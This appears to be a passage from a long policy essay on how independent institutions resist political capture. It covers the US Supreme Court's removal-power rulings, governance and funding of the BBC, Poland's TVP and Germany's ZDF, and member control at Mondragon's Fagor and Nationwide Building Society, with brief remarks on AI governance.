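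Chief Justice John Roberts's argument is about delegation. He quotes James Madison, who told the First Congress in 1789 that removal preserved a "chain of dependence", in which officers depend on the president, who depends on the community. Roberts argues that a commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss breaks this chain, so voters no longer know whom to blame. He also doubts that protected commissions are independent, because they may only become more obedient to Congress.

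This is a good argument for the override test but a weaker one for equal say, because a president who can dismiss all the commissioners can also order them to act against rivals or favour friends. Congress designed the FTC to have five members from both parties, but it now has two, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review. Most such commissions are probably now as exposed to presidential pressure as the Tennessee Valley Authority.

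On the same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), by five votes to four. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038, over an accusation that she made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. She denies it. The law allows the president to remove a governor only "for cause". The Court held that judges may review his reasons, that the cause must meet a "substantial threshold", and that Cook was entitled to see the evidence and reply before any dismissal. It did not decide whether the accusation would be enough to remove her.

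Roberts based the exception on history. The federal government partly owned the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, but the directors who ran it answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted the bank "under a private not a public Direction" because he thought people would lose confidence in a bank that politicians might manipulate. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* calls this reading of history questionable, because the early banks were profit-seeking corporations with no responsibility for monetary policy.

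Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* offers a more convincing explanation, that a majority of the justices thought the consequences of political control over interest rates would be unacceptable. This is close to Kydland and Prescott's argument. But it is hard to explain why the argument should protect only monetary policy, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pressed in her dissent in *Slaughter*. A president can also gain in the short run by going easy on a large employer that has broken competition law, and companies that expect this will be less careful to obey the law.

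### What is left of independence

Even the Fed's protection is incomplete. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook in October 2026. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and an official he appointed to lead another agency. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide whether the accusation itself is a good enough reason.

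Presidents can also influence the Fed by choosing its members. Trump put Stephen Miran on the board while Miran was on unpaid leave from a White House job, The Japan Times reported, and Kevin Warsh has replaced Powell as chair. The Senate can resist such choices. According to Brookings, the Justice Department dropped a criminal investigation of Powell in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would not let Warsh's nomination proceed until it did. This check worked, but it depended on one senator in a closely divided committee rather than on any rule.

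For other commissions, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out what Congress can still do. It can take back powers it has delegated, though a president would probably veto that. It can also require a quorum or a supermajority vote, so that a commission cannot act without the minority party. Such rules can stop a president from using a commission but cannot make it do its job, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's months without a quorum showed.

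Congress cannot safely avoid the ruling by giving new tasks to the Fed either. Brookings points to a footnote in which Roberts declined to extend the exception to future regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. Supervising AI companies would surely be such a power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court may look for precedents from the founding era when it judges protections for other officials. Any limit on dismissing the commissioners in Sanders's AI bill would have to pass that test. The First Bank is the obvious precedent for public shares in a private company, but the independence Roberts admired came from letting its private shareholders choose the directors.

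## Public broadcasters: the BBC, Poland's TVP and Germany's ZDF

Just as ministers who control a central bank can cut interest rates before an election, those who control a public broadcaster can influence what voters hear about everything the government has done. Researchers call it media capture when politicians or their business allies gain lasting control over what a news organisation reports.

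Legal ownership is a poor guide to which public broadcasters are at risk of political control. The Polish state owns every share in TVP, while Britain's BBC and Germany's ZDF have no shareholders. In all three countries, politicians have fought over who sets the budget and who can appoint and dismiss the people in charge.

### The BBC's charter and its income

The BBC exists under a royal charter that sets out its purposes, governance and funding. The monarch grants the charter on ministers' advice. Parliament debates a draft, but the government decides the text. The current charter took effect in 2017 and expires on 31 December 2027. *Britain's Story* (2025), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport consultation paper that opened the latest review, acknowledges that the BBC would cease to exist when the charter expires if no new one replaced it.

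Ministers choose five of the ten non-executive members of the BBC's board: the chair and one member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The board selects the other five and appoints the director general, who has the final say over programmes. This puts some distance between ministers and the newsroom, but the choice of chair can still go badly wrong. Richard Sharp, whom Boris Johnson's government appointed in 2021, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not told the selection panel about his part in connecting the head of the civil service with a man who was offering to help Johnson get a personal loan.

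The government also sets the licence fee, now £180 a year, which a household must pay to watch live television or the BBC's iPlayer. The director general told MPs in July 2026 that ministers had frozen it in nine of the last 16 years. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, nine frozen years would cut the fee's real value by 23 per cent without an announced cut. The BBC's real income from the fee has fallen by over 30 per cent in a decade, partly because fewer people pay. About 94 per cent of adults use the BBC each month, but only 80 per cent of households have a licence.

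### The resignations of November 2025

In early November 2025 the Daily Telegraph published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC board's editorial standards committee. His most damaging example was an edition of the current affairs programme *Panorama* shown a week before the 2024 US election. Its editors had joined two parts of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, spoken more than 50 minutes apart, so that he seemed to tell the crowd in a single statement to walk to the Capitol and fight. On 9 November the director general, Tim Davie, and the head of BBC News, Deborah Turness, resigned. City AM's *BBC charter review opens with trust broken and money running out* reported that Trump sued the BBC the following month.

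The edit was a serious error, and it came to light because the board had an adviser outside the newsroom. One reading is that the system worked, though a year late and only after a leak. Others saw political pressure from inside the board. Sir Robbie Gibb, a government appointee and former communications director for a Conservative prime minister, sat on the same committee. Both readings may be partly right. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, told MPs that he had since widened the committee's membership and given it more power to have mistakes corrected (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 8 July 2026).

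### What the charter review may change

In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 13 July, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said she wanted to stop appointing the BBC board's four national members and to add staff representatives. She said the national members had damaged the BBC's reputation through no fault of their own. The government would still choose the chair, because ministers have to answer to Parliament when something goes wrong at the BBC. She also promised a permanent charter, although the BBC's remit, structure and funding would still be negotiated every decade. When a Conservative MP pressed her, she conceded that the only practical difference was that nobody would question the BBC's right to exist.

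The BBC has asked for more than this, including a clear and transparent process for choosing the chair. Shah also wants an independent body to set the licence fee. Nandy was wary of that because the fee is compulsory and she thinks elected politicians should be accountable for it. She replied that "in the end, that is democracy" when an MP raised the possibility of a government hostile to the BBC.

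This is a fair defence of the override test, but it doesn't address the most effective form of pressure, which is control of the fee. A hostile government that could choose only the chair would still face nine other non-executives, while one that set the fee could make the whole board cut programmes. *Britain's Story* itself rules out paying for the BBC from general taxation because of the risk of political interference, and a minister who can freeze the fee poses a milder version of that risk.

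UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) records that a committee of MPs called in October for an end to political appointments to the board. The Media Reform Coalition's *BBC Charter Review Submission to the Culture Media and Sport Select Committee* (2026) goes further, proposing to turn the BBC into a mutual owned and run by the British public as members, with defined powers over its decisions. All households would pay a levy in place of the licence fee. Nandy said she had looked closely at earlier proposals for a mutual, but called the National Trust, a heritage charity with millions of members, "quite a cautionary tale", without explaining why. Rival campaigns have fought over elections to the Trust's governing council in recent years, and they would have much more to gain from controlling a broadcaster.

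Nandy has also rejected a household levy, because it would fall hardest on poorer families. Yet the BBC could raise the same amount from a fee of about £144 if every household paid, instead of 80 per cent. The government is considering whether to extend the licence fee to people who subscribe to streaming services such as Netflix. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that this could bring the BBC an additional £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). More than 600,000 people have signed a petition against the idea, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that he had not decided (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*). Officials said in July that they aimed to settle the government's detailed proposals by the end of 2026.

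### Poland: two takeovers of the same company

Law and Justice, a nationalist conservative party, won the Polish presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. At the end of December its MPs passed a law that ended the terms of TVP's managers and let the treasury minister choose their successors. Until then, that power had belonged to the National Broadcasting Council, a regulator that the constitution charges with protecting free speech and the public interest in broadcasting. Within days the minister put Jacek Kurski, a former politician from the party, in charge of TVP. In mid-2016 parliament gave the power of appointment to a new National Media Council, on which the ruling party held three of the five seats.

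Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that it was unconstitutional for parliament to cut the broadcasting regulator out of these appointments. The government kept its new council anyway. International observers concluded that TVP's coverage favoured the governing side in the 2020 presidential election and the October 2023 parliamentary election, which Law and Justice lost.

The new coalition under Donald Tusk could not easily change the law, because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto any amendment. On 19 December 2023 the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, instead used company law, acting as the sole shareholder to dismiss TVP's management and supervisory boards. Its news channel went off the air the next day. Duda then vetoed a spending bill that included 3 billion zlotys for public media. Sienkiewicz responded by putting TVP into liquidation,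 which let him appoint a liquidator to run the company while it kept broadcasting.

The government argued that the 2016 ruling had deprived the National Media Council of its legal basis, so an owner's ordinary rights applied. Its opponents replied that media law overrides company law, and that the ruling had defended an independent regulator's role, not a minister's. In January 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal sided with the opponents. The government disregarded the decision because Law and Justice had filled some of the Tribunal's seats unlawfully. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had criticised the first takeover, also had serious doubts about the legality of the second. Officials at the court that keeps the company register gave conflicting answers before registering the liquidation in 2024.

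The two takeovers had different aims, and the second replaced a channel that had plainly failed in its duty to be impartial. But Law and Justice needed an act of parliament to take control of TVP, while Sienkiewicz needed only the state's shares, which any later minister could try to use the same way. Full public ownership made TVP easier for a government to take over, whether to restore its impartiality or to use it for the government's own ends.

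### Germany: a limit on politicians

The German states founded ZDF by treaty in 1961, partly because the Constitutional Court had stopped the federal government from setting up its own television company. A large television council, with members from churches, unions, business and other groups, oversees ZDF's programmes and elects its director general. A smaller administrative board supervises the budget and must approve the choice of editor-in-chief.

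In 2009 ZDF's director general wanted to keep the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, but conservative politicians on the administrative board opposed this. Brender received seven of the 14 votes and needed nine. Two states challenged ZDF's governance rules in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in March 2014.

The Court based its ruling on the constitutional guarantee of broadcasting freedom, which requires broadcasters to be organised so that they reflect the variety of opinion in society and the state cannot control them. It allowed politicians on the supervisory bodies, since they too can represent public concerns, but limited members close to the state to a third of each body. The Court counted ministers, members of parliament, senior political officials, local government leaders and party delegates as close to the state, because all of them have an interest in winning or keeping power.

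The limit matters because electing a director general takes three-fifths of the television council. Before the reform, 34 of its 77 members, or about 44 per cent, were close to the state. A candidate needed 47 votes, so any 31 members could block one. The reformed council has 60 members, of whom up to 20 may be close to the state, and blocking a candidate takes 25. Even if those 20 all voted together, they would need five other members.

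The Court also barred the executive from decisively influencing who fills the independent seats, and required that members be free from instructions and removable only for good cause. One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought this was too lenient and wanted members of the executive off the bodies altogether. His worry was reasonable, because council members have long met in two informal groups, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and a church or union delegate can join either.

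German courts also protect the broadcasters' funding. Households pay a monthly contribution, now €18.36, and an independent commission calculates how much the broadcasters need. The state parliaments set the amount but can depart from the commission's figure only for narrow reasons. When Saxony-Anhalt blocked an 86-cent increase in 2020, the Constitutional Court put it into effect the following year. But this protection is slow. Germany's public broadcasters went back to the Court in November 2024 because the states had not agreed to the next increase.

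### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, now imposes similar principles on every member state, so it covers Poland and Germany but not Britain. Its rules for public broadcasters took effect on 8 August 2025. Governments must appoint the heads of these broadcasters through open procedures, with criteria set in advance and terms long enough to make them independent. Governments may dismiss a head early only in exceptional cases, when the person no longer meets the conditions for the job, and must give reasons that a court can review. Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable, and an independent body must monitor compliance with these rules.

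Both Polish takeovers would have been hard to defend under these rules, because each removed a whole management at once without showing that any individual was unfit. In 2024, before the rules applied, Slovakia's parliament abolished the public broadcaster and created a new one, and the director general lost his job as a result. Governments that want to avoid the Act may well do the same and argue that closing an institution is different from dismissing its head.

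Enforcement depends on national courts and on the European Commission, which can take a country to the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2025 the Commission began proceedings against Hungary, whose government had already asked that court to annul the Act. Such cases usually take years, while the two takeovers in Poland took a few days each.

The table compares the rules under which the three broadcasters have worked.

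| | BBC, under the current charter | TVP, 2016 to 2023 | ZDF, since the 2014 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Chartered corporation without shareholders | Company wholly owned by the state | Public institution under a treaty between the states |
| Who appoints the overseers | Ministers choose five of ten non-executives | Parliament's majority chose three of the National Media Council's five members | Mostly social groups and the states, with state-linked members capped at a third |
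| Who sets the income | Ministers | Parliament, through large yearly grants on top of a licence fee | State parliaments, bound closely to an independent commission's figure |
| Who can dismiss the head | The board | The National Media Council | The administrative board, with the television council's consent and for serious cause |

In each case, control depended on the rules for appointments, money and dismissal rather than on public ownership itself. TVP had the clearest public owner of the three and the least protection from the government of the day. A law that put an AI company under public ownership would have to set the same kinds of rules, and a government might be tempted to leave them vague to keep those powers for itself.

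### Who decides how broadcasters use AI

At the BBC, executives rather than board members have made most of the visible decisions about AI. Rhodri Talfan Davies, then director of nations and now deputy director general, set out principles in October 2023 on transparency, human creativity and social responsibility, as Fortune (2024) reported. An internal steering group oversees generative AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*, and the guidance told staff not to use it for factual research or producing news stories. The BBC has allowed narrower uses. IBC, a trade publication, describes trials in which AI tools turned local radio football commentary into live text, which journalists checked before publication, and others in which AI translated news reports for the BBC's language services. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is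 reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, found that the BBC requires human review of such work.

Matt Brittin, a former Google executive who became the BBC's director general in May 2026, told MPs that he had set up a group to speed up approval of new tools for making and distributing programmes.

Public broadcasters in Germany and Poland have made public mistakes with AI. In February 2026 ZDF apologised after its evening news programme showed AI-generated footage in a report on US immigration raids. In October 2024 a small public radio station in Kraków replaced its presenters with AI-generated ones, and one of them conducted a fake interview with a Nobel prize-winning poet who had died in 2012. The station dropped the experiment after about a week of protests. The man who had approved it was both the station's editor-in-chief and its liquidator, because the government had put Poland's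 regional public stations into liquidation along with TVP. The European Broadcasting Union, to which public broadcasters across the continent belong, published shared principles in *Harnessing AI for PSM* (2025), but it does not run its members' newsrooms.

Recommendations may matter more than any of this, because they determine which programmes people come across. Brittin wants iPlayer's system to learn from viewers as YouTube's does, but with "public service value at its heart". He compared it to the old job of the scheduler, who placed a worthy programme straight after a popular one, hoping people would keep watching.

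Somebody has to turn that aim into numbers. Suppose a viewer is 60 per cent likely to watch another thriller to the end and 15 per cent likely to finish a documentary about the local council. A system that maximises viewing will suggest the thriller unless the BBC counts a finished documentary as worth more than four times a finished thriller. Whoever chooses that multiple is making the scheduler's decision for millions of people, and could be an engineer no board member has met.

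A government that captured a broadcaster could also use this setting to do quietly what TVP did openly. Lowering the weight on political documentaries would leave every programme available and every journalist in their job, but fewer people would see the documentaries that were awkward for the government. Regulators and television councils can judge whether a news bulletin was fair by watching it, but to judge recommendations that differ for each viewer, they would need the broadcaster to give them the weights and a record of what the system suggested.

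## Cooperatives and mutuals: Mondragon and Nationwide

Public broadcasters are vulnerable because ministers and parliaments stand between them and the public. Campaigners hope to remove that link by making the BBC's audience its member-owners. Cooperatives and mutuals already have no such link, because their owners are the people who work in them or use them, and no minister votes on their behalf. These owners should also know more about the organisation than the general public would, since workers see the factory every day and savers notice a poor interest rate.

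We can check whether such owners keep better control by looking at two large organisations. Mondragon is a group of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. Nationwide is Britain's biggest building society, a lender owned by its savers and borrowers.

### The degeneration thesis

A member-owned organisation degenerates when its members lose control of it or it turns into an ordinary firm. The degeneration thesis is the claim that this happens to every cooperative that survives. *Worker cooperative regeneration* (Garcia and McLachlan, 2025) describes the thesis as the view that cooperatives must either copy the forms and priorities of capitalist business or struggle to stay viable.

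The British social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb similarly concluded in 1914 that workers' cooperatives fail either as businesses or as democracies. The sociologist Robert Michels had proposed a mechanism in 1911. He studied Germany's Social Democratic Party because it believed in equality, so if power gathered at the top there, it would probably do so anywhere. He argued that a large membership cannot decide everything, so it appoints officials. The officials gain skills, control of the funds and a hold over the party's newspapers, while most members lose interest. The officials then care more about keeping the organisation and their jobs than about its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

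Albert Meister, another sociologist, turned the idea into a life cycle with four stages. During conquest, enthusiastic members decide everything together, but the business is weak. During economic consolidation, members who want conventional management argue with those who want to protect the original ideals, and the first group usually wins. During coexistence, members accept market methods, and democracy shrinks to an elected board. In the last stage, administrative power, the managers take full control.

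Chris Cornforth and his colleagues pointed out in 1988 that a cooperative can lose its legal form, its goals or its members' control without losing the others. The thesis combines these changes into one.

A cooperative can lose its legal form in a single vote, if the members sell it, or gradually, if they hire people without making them members. Members can earn more by not admitting new workers. Suppose 100 members share a profit of £1 million, or £10,000 each, and hiring 50 more people would add £250,000 to the profit. Each member would get £8,333 if the newcomers joined as members, but £12,500 if the newcomers were only employees. Members who think mainly of their own income will stop admitting others, and in time a small group of owners will employ everybody else.

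A cooperative's goals can change while its legal form stays the same, for example if it begins to put growth ahead of its members' jobs. Building societies look fairly healthy in this respect, at least by their own account. The Building Societies Association's *Building Society Sector Growth Plan* (2025) reports that 23 per cent of building society workers say they aim to maximise profits, against 82 per cent of bank employees.

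Members can also lose control of an organisation that keeps both its form and its goals. For example, a building society could keep offering cheap mortgages for decades while its managers made every decision, which would serve members well as customers but fail them as owners.

Cornforth (1995), in *Patterns of Cooperative Management*, looked for degeneration in four long-standing British worker cooperatives. Growth and pressure for efficiency had led all of them to create management structures and more specialised jobs. He concluded that degeneration was not inevitable and described how cooperatives could recover lost democratic control. According to a summary by GEO, a magazine about cooperatives, he thought formal managers less dangerous than informal elites, who manage without anyone acknowledging it and so answer to nobody. He advised cooperatives to review their performance regularly,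 both as businesses and as democracies.

Four cases can refute a law that allows no exceptions, but they can't show how common the exceptions are. Cornforth chose cooperatives that had lasted and done well, so his sample leaves out any that failed or were sold.

### How Fagor grew and collapsed

In 2018 Mondragon had 81,837 employees in about 264 firms, 98 of them cooperatives. Many of the employees were not members. Only a third of the 30,903 people at the supermarket chain Eroski, the largest cooperative, were worker members, and 37 per cent of the group's industrial workers worked in subsidiaries that were not cooperatives. These figures come from Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2020), *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives*, a study of the group's most famous failure.

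Five former students of a technical college founded Fagor Electrodomésticos, a maker of household appliances, in 1956, and for decades it was the largest industrial cooperative in the world. Each member had one vote in the General Assembly, whatever their job or investment. The assembly voted on the business plan, mergers and profits, and elected a Governing Council of 12 members, which appointed the senior managers. The assembly also elected a Social Council of 40 to 60 members to take workers' grievances to management.

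When Fagor bought a struggling Spanish competitor with 790 employees in 1989, it offered those employees membership. It made no such offer to workers at the foreign firms it bought later, including a Polish company with 1,760 employees in 1999 and the French appliance maker Brandt, with 4,700, in 2005. By 2006 Fagor employed 10,543 people in 18 plants across six countries. A year later it had 3,082 working members, so fewer than a third of its workers had a vote.

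Fagor borrowed heavily to pay for this expansion. Spain's property market crashed in 2008, people stopped buying appliances for new homes, and the firm entered insolvency proceedings in November 2013. GEO reported that Fagor had debts of €859 million, 5,642 jobs at risk and €100,000 left in its account.

Fagor's problems began before the crash that many academics blamed. Its share of the Spanish market fell from 24.7 per cent in 2000 to 18.4 per cent in 2007, while the market was still booming. One new fridge model had a 30 per cent return rate. Research described in the University of the Basque Country's *Human resources policies influenced the failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos* also links members' job security to absenteeism and criticises the firm for hiring relatives.

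### Why the members' oversight failed

Basterretxea and colleagues interviewed 30 people between 2015 and 2018 and read the firm's internal reports. They describe members who had great power over some decisions and hardly any over others.

Members had the most power where their own jobs and pay were at stake. The fridge business lost about €11 million a year, but it employed more than 600 members. Managers never proposed closing it because they expected to lose the vote, so the members' veto worked without being used. In 2012 Fagor still made only 32 per cent of its products in low-wage countries, against 62 per cent at Electrolux and 70 per cent at Samsung.

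Attendance at the assembly followed the same pattern. In May 2008 24.7 per cent of members voted, but in November 88.7 per cent turned out to decide whether to give up their Christmas bonus. The members agreed to give it up by 1,262 votes to 1,149.

The members mostly trusted the managers on strategy. They approved the purchase of Brandt, the deal that added most to the firm's debt, with 82 per cent of the vote. One member of the Governing Council told the researchers that he could not judge whether it was a good idea and had trusted the chief executive. A manager estimated that until 2010 only four or five of the council's 12 members knew enough to question the executives. The council and the assembly approved multi-million-euro investments with little debate but argued at length about small matters such as parking.

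The council corrected this trust mainly by dismissing people when results were bad. Fagor had four chief executives and four presidents of the Governing Council between 2006 and 2013, and some interviewees thought new managers lost their jobs before they could achieve anything. A Basque official described the council's attitude as "I'll let you do it, I don't understand it", followed by a demand for the manager's dismissal if the plan failed. Fagor's members had plenty of power to override managers but little information.

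Fifteen of the people interviewed were senior executives at Fagor and four were managers at Mondragon's head office, while only six were rank-and-file members. Managers have an interest in blaming members' ignorance for a strategy that managers proposed. However, several Social Council members accepted much of the criticism, and one said that defending loss-making jobs was a huge part of their guilt.

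Fagor had survived serious crises in the 1970s and 1980s under the same basic rules. It was smaller then, but older interviewees also remembered overseers who no longer existed by 2013. In 1983 the president of its regional group of cooperatives called for replacing three of the four top managers and every plant manager. Until 1991, Mondragon's bank had a division that replaced managers at cooperatives in trouble. The bank's supervisory role also shrank when the Bank of Spain made it lend less to the group. The lending limit was sensible regulation and probably saved the bank when Fagor failed, but it removed an overseer with its own information and a good reason to use it. In Fagor's last years, Mondragon's chief executive and finance director were both former Fagor managers.

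### What Mondragon and the Basque government changed

Mondragon had already tried the obvious remedy, training. From 2000 it offered future council members a 100-hour course, but most interviewees thought it naive to expect any course to prepare a factory worker to supervise a multinational.

The Basque government responded by drafting a law to raise the maximum share of independent, outside members on a governing council from a quarter to a third, and to let cooperatives pay them. Basque law had allowed independent members since 1993, but Fagor and most other Mondragon cooperatives never appointed any. They are common elsewhere, and a study by Johnston Birchall of 60 large cooperatives in six industries found that about half had them on their boards. But expert councils are less representative of the membership, so a cooperative may improve its oversight by giving its members less say.

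Other cooperatives have tried to keep democratic decision-making in small groups. A study of French worker cooperatives suggests that boards are no longer competent to make strategic decisions once membership passes about 250. Ulma, a cooperative in the Mondragon group until 2022, grew by creating new cooperatives instead of expanding the old one. Fagor Arrasate and Fagor Ederlan, which share the Fagor name but survived the collapse, discuss their strategic plans in several small councils.

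Admitting the excluded workers as members is the most direct form of regeneration. Bretos and Errasti complain that research on cooperatives in a global economy has generally neglected this option. Fagor Ederlan, which makes car parts, turned a subsidiary in the neighbouring region of Navarre into a cooperative. By 2020 it had 455 worker members, 68 per cent of them manual workers.

AI might help with a weakness that training could not fix. As early as the 1980s, Fagor's members complained that they received large amounts of accounts and plans they could not understand. An AI assistant could explain a business plan to each member and point out its weakest assumptions. Like a ministry, though, the members would need an assistant that the managers did not control. They would also have to want to use it, and Fagor's low attendance at ordinary meetings suggests that many would not.

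### Nationwide buys a bank

Everyone with a personal current account, savings account or mortgage at Nationwide is a member. Of its roughly 16 million members, more than 9 million can vote. They elect the board, which appoints the executives. A member needs 250 nominations to stand for the board, and 500 members can put a resolution to the annual meeting, according to Nationwide's *Our Annual General Meeting* (2026).

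In March 2024 Nationwide's board agreed to buy Virgin Money, a listed bank, for £2.9 billion. Virgin Money's shareholders voted on the deal, as City AM's *Virgin Money shareholders approve £2.9bn Nationwide takeover despite analyst warnings* reported, but Nationwide's members did not.

The *Building Societies Act 1986* requires a society's members to approve some purchases, but a purchase made without their approval is still valid. Co-op News' *Nationwide plan to buy Virgin Money divides analysts and members* cites a Guardian columnist who explained that the rule does not cover buying a business much like the society's own. He also argued that a vote would break the takeover rules, which bar bidders from making an offer depend on a subjective judgement. Nationwide relied instead on its own poll of 10,499 members, in which 44 per cent supported the deal, 8 per cent opposed it and 48 per cent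 were neutral.

The poll is better evidence than critics allowed, since a well-drawn sample of that size would be accurate to within about one percentage point. But the society chose the questions and could have ignored the answers, so the poll gave members no power over what happened next.

### One tick for the whole ballot

Nationwide members who do vote usually follow the board's recommendations. An option at the top of the voting form, called Quick Vote, lets them do so on every item with a single tick. According to *Nationwide's AGM* (2026) by ShareSoc, a group that represents individual shareholders, the board introduced Quick Vote in 2006 without asking the members, and 87 per cent of voters used it in 2025.

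That figure helps to interpret one of the society's large majorities. In 2025 the board proposed raising the maximum pay of the chief executive, Debbie Crosbie, by 43 per cent, to £6.9 million. The members' vote on this was only advisory, according to Co-op News' *Nationwide Building Society faces backlash over CEO’s 43% pay rise* (2025). At the same meeting, 95.37 per cent backed the annual pay report, according to Nationwide's *Results of AGM* (2025).

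About 672,000 members voted on that pay report. If 87 per cent of them ticked Quick Vote, only about 87,000 voted item by item, and all 30,708 votes against must have come from this group. That means about 35 per cent of the group opposed the report, 10 per cent withheld their vote and 55 per cent approved it. The board would probably have won without Quick Vote, but by a much smaller margin.

Nationwide defended the pay by saying that Crosbie would still earn much less than the heads of the other large banks. Peter Hunt, who runs a consultancy for mutuals, went further and asked how he, as a member, would know what an executive should earn. It's a fair question, but it applies equally to mergers and strategy, and anyone who accepts the argument in all of these cases has given up on control by members.

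### The 2026 election

James Sherwin-Smith, a member who objected to the lack of scrutiny of the Virgin Money deal, stood for Nationwide's board in 2026. He was the first member to reach the ballot by nomination since 2005, and the last director chosen that way had retired in 2002. He said he had submitted 700 endorsements, and Scottish Financial News' *Nationwide faces democratic test as member secures rare ballot spot* (2026) reports that he qualified with 256, six more than he needed.

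The board recommended that members vote against Sherwin-Smith, saying he had no relevant experience of running a board. It kept Quick Vote for the election, so each Quick Vote tick counted as a vote against him. Sherwin-Smith also claimed that Nationwide's general secretary had offered to help him become a director of a smaller society if he withdrew (Norman, 2026, *Nationwide rebel claims mutual offered help for board seat at rival*). Nationwide denied making the offer. Navendu Mishra, an MP, wrote to the chancellor about Quick Vote, but that June the Treasury took the position that societies and their members should generally settle such matters themselves (minister's answer in Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Building Societies*).

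Sherwin-Smith lost by 532,151 votes to 75,939, winning 12.49 per cent of the vote, according to Nationwide's *AGM results* (2026). Whether he persuaded the members who read the arguments depends on how many used Quick Vote. If more than 75 per cent of the votes in his contest came from Quick Vote, he won a majority of the rest. At the previous year's rate of 87 per cent, he would have won nearly all of them. But the publicity may well have led more members to vote item by item, and some who used Quick Vote will have read the board's advice and agreed with it.

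### The societies that became banks

Nationwide's critics fear that it will become a bank in all but name. Other building societies became banks in law after the *Building Societies Act 1986* allowed members to vote to convert their society into a company with shareholders. Six societies converted and sold shares on the stock market. The Act also stops a society from dissolving to avoid the conversion procedure, unless the regulator consents.

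| Society | Converted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander, a Spanish bank, bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | It merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001, and Lloyds took over the combined bank in 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in 2008 and later sold its branches and savings business to Virgin Money |
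| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government nationalised its mortgages in 2008, and Santander took its savings business and branches |

None of the six is still an independent company, while about 40 building societies remain. When Nationwide bought Virgin Money, it returned what was left of Northern Rock to mutual ownership.

Conversion did not cause all of this. Two of the six were takeover targets rather than failures, and building societies also failed in the financial crisis. Nationwide took over the savers and branches of one of them, the Dunfermline Building Society, in 2009.

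Members voted for these conversions, so it would be wrong to call them a loss of member control. They had a good financial reason, since each received free shares or cash. Suppose a mutual's better interest rates were worth £30 a year to a saver. A windfall of £1,000 would equal about 33 years of that benefit. The money came from reserves that earlier members had built up, and future members lost the chance to own the society. Nationwide's members narrowly rejected conversion in 1998. By then the society had begun to require new members to give any future windfall to charity, which removed most of the temptation to convert.

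### Survival and turnout elsewhere

Cooperatives do not seem to be unusually fragile. Gabriel Burdín followed Uruguayan firms through social security records from 1997 to 2009 and found that worker-managed firms had a 29 per cent lower risk of closing than conventional ones. In the United States, Blasi, Kruse and Weltmann compared private companies that had employee share plans in 1988 with similar ones that did not. By 2001 the companies with plans were half as likely to have gone bankrupt or closed. Employees in such plans hold their shares through a trust and seldom choose the board, so the American result is about the benefits of owning shares, not about control. Neither study was an experiment, and workers may be more willing to buy into firms that already have good prospects.

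Cooperatives are much better at surviving than at keeping their members involved. Studies reviewed by Basterretxea and colleagues find that participation tends to fall as cooperatives age and grow. In 2016 the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American research and campaign group, reported that more than 70 per cent of rural electricity cooperatives had turnout below 10 per cent. At the Coventry, another large British building society, 61,122 members voted in 2026, or 4.93 per cent of those eligible (Coventry Building Society's *AGM results* (2026)).

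ShareSoc reports that turnout at Nationwide fell from about 10 per cent in 2006 to about 4 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to count all 16 million members. Among the 9 million who could vote, turnout was about 7 per cent, higher than the Coventry's. Comparisons between societies are unreliable unless they all count members the same way.

Contested elections are rare at Nationwide but were common at Fagor, where the Governing Council and the Social Council each proposed half of the candidates. The Social Council often picked people with a record of fighting management. According to the managers, these members kept acting like union representatives after they joined the Governing Council. Competition for seats gave Fagor's workers a stronger voice but did not make the council better informed.

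### Satisfied members or powerless ones

We cannot tell from turnout alone whether members who do not vote are content, think one vote in 600,000 makes no difference, or have concluded that the board will do what it likes.

Crosbie's maximum pay comes to about 43p for each of Nationwide's 16 million members, and few people would read a pay report for that. The price of Virgin Money comes to about £181 each, although Nationwide got a bank for the money. Members had an advisory vote on pay but no vote on the purchase. Low turnout on pay is therefore weak evidence that members have lost control, and the lack of a vote on the purchase is a better reason to worry.

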